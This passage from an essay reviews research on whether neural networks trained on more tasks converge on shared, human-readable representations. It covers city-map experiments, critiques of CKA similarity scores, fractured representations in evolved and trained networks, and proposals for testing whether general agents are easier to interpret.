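Models trained on different single tasks arranged the cities differently. The distance task produced threads, the angle task a smooth sheet and the compass task separate clusters. Park compared models that had no task in common, using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 that is high when the same pairs of cities are similar in both models. As the number of tasks per model rose from one to three, the models became more alike, and the average score levelled off at about 0.85 in the upper layers. Better performance doesn't explain the rise, since the single-task models were also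 accurate, except on the crossing task, which no model learned alone but every model learned alongside a second task.

In a model trained on all seven tasks, Park plotted the cities' representations along the directions in which they varied most. The plot looked like a map of the world, although the analysis used no coordinates.

These results support the claim that generality makes models' representations more alike, but they provide little evidence about whether it makes models omit less. Every single-task model except the crossing model already encoded the map. Park fitted a linear probe, which predicts each coordinate as a weighted sum of a model's internal numbers, and its predictions for these models were almost perfect.

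This is less surprising given that each of Park's tasks is a large family of tasks. The distance task covers about 12.9 million pairs of cities, and each model saw only a million examples, so it couldn't have memorised all the answers. The distances between all the cities also determine the map, except for its orientation and whether it is mirrored. A model that can answer any distance question is therefore closer to an agent with many goals than to one with a single reward.

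The added tasks mainly changed the encoding. According to *Multi-Task Pretraining Drives Representational Convergence*, which reports the same experiments, training on several tasks strengthens an existing map until it dominates the representation. This is some of the best evidence that more tasks can make a network easier to read, because a person could notice the map without knowing to look for it. But Park doesn't know why this happens. Also, the models predict text and never act on a world that responds.

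### Adding cities to a finished model

Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic Ocean, collectively called Atlantis, and continued training the seven-task model on questions about them. If the model relied on one shared map, learning a city's location through one task should have let it answer questions about that city in all seven.

This worked for some tasks. Training on angles improved the model on every kind of question about Atlantis, while training on distances improved it only on distances. Training on two tasks together often worked less well than training on the better one alone if the pair included distance, though Park had expected it to work at least as well. When Park used a probe trained on the other cities to locate Atlantis, the errors were nearly ten times as large after training with distance as after training without it.

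A model that had seen Atlantis from the start could locate it as well as any other city, so the position of Atlantis was not the problem. Park calls distance a "divergent" task because models trained on distance alone were the least similar to the others. This dissimilarity correlates with the poor results with Atlantis, but the reason is unknown.

A visible map can thus be a poor guide to how a network will learn. With some kinds of training, the seven-task model would not fit a new city into its existing map, though someone who had seen that map might reasonably expect it to.

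### The dispute over what converges

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found two reasons why some scores used to show convergence are misleading. First, wide networks describe each item with many numbers, so when there are few items, even unrelated representations get a high CKA score. For moderate widths, the score expected by chance is roughly the number of dimensions divided by the number of items. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, which favours deep networks because they have more layers that could match.

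Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the items so that they no longer corresponded and measuring how high the scores rose by chance. After the correction, the trend towards greater agreement largely disappeared for CKA and similar measures. It remained for measures of which items are neighbours, but not for measures of the distances between them.

Park's result holds up fairly well against this criticism. The comparison covered about 4,500 cities, each represented by 256 numbers, so the score expected by chance is only about 0.06. Park also compared models at fixed layers. But CKA gives the most weight to the directions in which a representation varies most, so strengthening an existing map would raise the score even if the models learned nothing new about the cities.

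In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once when they compared a measure based on which items are nearby with one based on distances across the whole dataset. They add a measure that covers the whole dataset but ignores distances. For each model, it connects all the items using the set of links with the smallest total length, then counts how many links two models share. More capable vision and language models also shared more of these links. Agreement weakened when the researchers required the lengths of the shared links to match as well. If the items were cities, for example, two models might both link Lisbon to Madrid and Madrid to Paris but disagree about the distances.

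*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) offers an explanation for this pattern. They suppose that each object has a few attributes, and that a model represents the object by adding up one direction for each attribute. Objects that share many attributes then end up close together in any good model, but the exact distances depend on how much weight each model gives to each attribute. If this is right, models can group objects in the same way even though their training determines which similarities matter most. Shared categories depend only on the grouping, so the loss of agreement about distances may not matter much to people trying to understand a model's concepts.

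Similarity between models' representations can also have little to do with whether the models answer correctly. Usama and Chang (2026) compared language models on 800 reasoning problems in *Convergence Without Understanding*. The models' representations were more alike on problems that most of them failed (CKA of 0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830), except in mathematics, where they were more alike on the easier problems. Similarity was also high in the layers before the point where a model's activations could be used to predict whether it would answer correctly (0.875), and low in the layers after it (0.274). Usama and Chang conclude that the models share ways of reading the problem more than ways of solving it.

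Their CKA scores need caution because each difficulty group had only about 200 problems, while the networks' layers have far more dimensions than that. Untrained networks scored higher than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612). But layer width has much less effect on counts of shared neighbours, and these showed the same difference between hard and easy problems. Models can therefore agree because they make the same mistakes or process their inputs in the same way.

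### Whether people's concepts track the world's structure

Huh and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that language models trained only on text arrange colours in much the same pattern as human perception does. They got a similar pattern from images, using only how often colours appear near each other. They also cite evidence that a model's resemblance to brain activity depends less on its particular task than on how general its representations are. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts from this that if brains share the representation that models converge on, whatever makes models agree more with one another should also make them more like brains.

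However, the data in these examples came from people, who wrote the text and designed ordinary cameras to record colour in three channels that suit the human eye. A model could reproduce human categories from such data even if those categories reflect human bodies and interests more than the world's structure. Huh and colleagues acknowledge the related bias that researchers often try to build systems that resemble people. They also accept that models with access to different information can't converge completely. An agent in a different body may have different sensors, and methods that learn by inferring actions keep only what the agent's body can affect. The agent's learned features also reflect assumptions about which tasks are likely.

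People's concepts serve people's tasks as well. You couldn't tell from a complete description of the plants in a garden which ones are weeds, because a weed is a plant that the gardener doesn't want. "Weed" is therefore a reward-relative abstraction, and an agent would have no use for it unless its task family included something like gardening. But a kitchen agent that had to serve every possible reward would need to distinguish every arrangement of crumbs on the table, where most people see only a clean table or a dirty one. Preparing an agent for more rewards can therefore bring its distinctions closer to people's at first, and then make them finer than people's.

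In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) make a related point from the philosophy of mind. Suppose an internal state becomes active when a system sees a dog, but also when it sees a horse in poor light. The correlation alone can't settle whether the state represents dogs and is sometimes wrong, or represents "a dog, or a horse in poor light" and is always right. On one influential view, what the state represents depends on its function, including how the rest of the system uses it. If so, similar patterns of activity in two models are not enough to show that the models represent the same thing, and it may make no sense to ask what a state represents apart from any task.

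A good reply to the worry about fine distinctions is that someone with a record of all six corridor states can recover the three rooms by ignoring the lamp, though nobody can recover the lamp's state from a record of the rooms alone. An agent that keeps everything therefore has the material for the human concept, even if none of its categories matches it. Somebody still has to work out which states to merge, which is simple with six states. In a kitchen seen through a camera, most of the work of recovering the concept "clean" is deciding which of countless arrangements it covers.

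### Fractured representations

Two networks with identical behaviour can be very different inside. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so the picture shows everything the network does. The activity of each internal neuron can also be drawn as a picture.

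The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. A visitor chose parents from 15 pictures, and the program randomly changed the networks that drew them to produce the next generation. Kumar and colleagues then trained a second network of the same design to reproduce the skull by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights in small steps to reduce its error.

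In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and different neurons correspond to parts such as the eyes and mouth. Changing one weight raises or lowers the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, symmetry appears only in the final layer, and changing any weight distorts the picture meaninglessly. Kumar and colleagues call such representations "fractured" because they split one concept into separate pieces, and "entangled" because features that should vary independently affect each other. They also examined combinations of neurons but found no hidden order.

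Both networks in the experiment have the same single task and differ in how they reached a solution. In the evolved skull's history, visitors had chosen symmetrical images long before anything looked like a skull, so later networks inherited the symmetry. When earlier research gave the same evolutionary algorithm a finished picture as its target, with no people choosing, the algorithm produced networks with many more neurons and connections than the originals. Human taste may therefore account for part of the evolved network's readability. In Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, AI agents did the choosing, and their skull was also less fractured than one trained directly. But those agents were vision-language models, which learn from human images and text.

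Kumar and colleagues ask what would happen if a network had to draw two skulls, or eight, or trillions. It might at some point reorganise itself around the fact that all skulls are roughly symmetrical, or it might just add more fragments and make smaller errors. They didn't run the experiment. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed to add up chickens, ducks and geese. Its successor GPT-4 could do both, but correct answers don't reveal whether it has one procedure for adding or several. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) notes that two representations can match on all the usual data and still differ once someone intervenes on what they represent. The invented cities exposed such a difference between a shared map and one that only looked shared.

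Kumar and colleagues also discuss a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the state of the board from its activations, so the network represented a concept that any player would recognise. Later analysis found that it tracked the board with a large collection of local rules, a method that a person may find alien even though the concept is familiar. One rule applies only when a player has just moved to a particular square and two specific squares beside it are occupied.

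### Knowing what to look for

Theorems about what an agent must represent can help people understand it, even if they don't guarantee a readable encoding. The researchers who found the Othello board knew what a board was, and Park could test for a map because the true coordinates were available. If a theorem shows that an agent with a certain level of skill must hold particular probabilities or coordinates, an interpreter knows what to look for. If the search fails, either the method is inadequate or the agent doesn't meet the theorem's conditions.

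This approach has limits. As Park warns, "linear probing only surfaces what we look for", and the single-task city models differed greatly in the directions the probe ignored. A probe can also find information the model doesn't use. Usama and Chang trained a probe on one language model to predict whether its answer would be correct, then applied the probe to other models. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Deleting this information from the models changed at most 5.5% of their predictions. The approach also fails, as certifying transitions does, when the agent knows its environment better than its supervisor does.

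### What is known about agents that act

Few studies have compared the representations of control agents trained on one task with those of agents trained on many. *Understanding RL Vision* comes fairly close. It analyses an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game with program-generated levels in which the agent must dodge enemies and traps to collect a coin. The article proposes a "diversity hypothesis", that agents become easier to interpret as their training environments become more varied, and supports it by measuring how interpretability relates to performance on new levels. However, only the levels varied, and the agent was always rewarded for collecting the coin.

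*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) studies control models that start from different pretrained vision networks. On five simulated tasks, training these models to predict the next state made their internal structures more alike, within limits set by their architecture. This suggests that sharing a prediction objective makes models more alike, but it doesn't show what happens as the number of rewards grows. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026) studies a related topic, namely which differences between situations an agent learns to ignore.

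The evidence is therefore strongest for the claim that general agents omit less. Wentworth's theorem and the proofs about many-goal agents both support it, as long as the added tasks require new distinctions and the agent performs well enough. The evidence for agreement between agents is moderate and comes mainly from models that classify images or predict text. It also concerns which things are related more than how far apart they are. Whether people understand general agents better is still largely untested. Park's visible map and the results from CoinRun are encouraging, but fractured representations show that an agent can perform well without being easy to understand.

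A direct test would train agents with the same body, environment and amount of data on one reward, on many rewards that people might want, or on the same number of random rewards. People would then study each agent's internal features and predict its behavior in new situations. If generality itself makes agents easier to understand, people should predict both kinds of many-reward agent better than the single-reward kind. If only the agents trained on rewards that people might want were easier to predict, the advantage would come from sharing human tasks.
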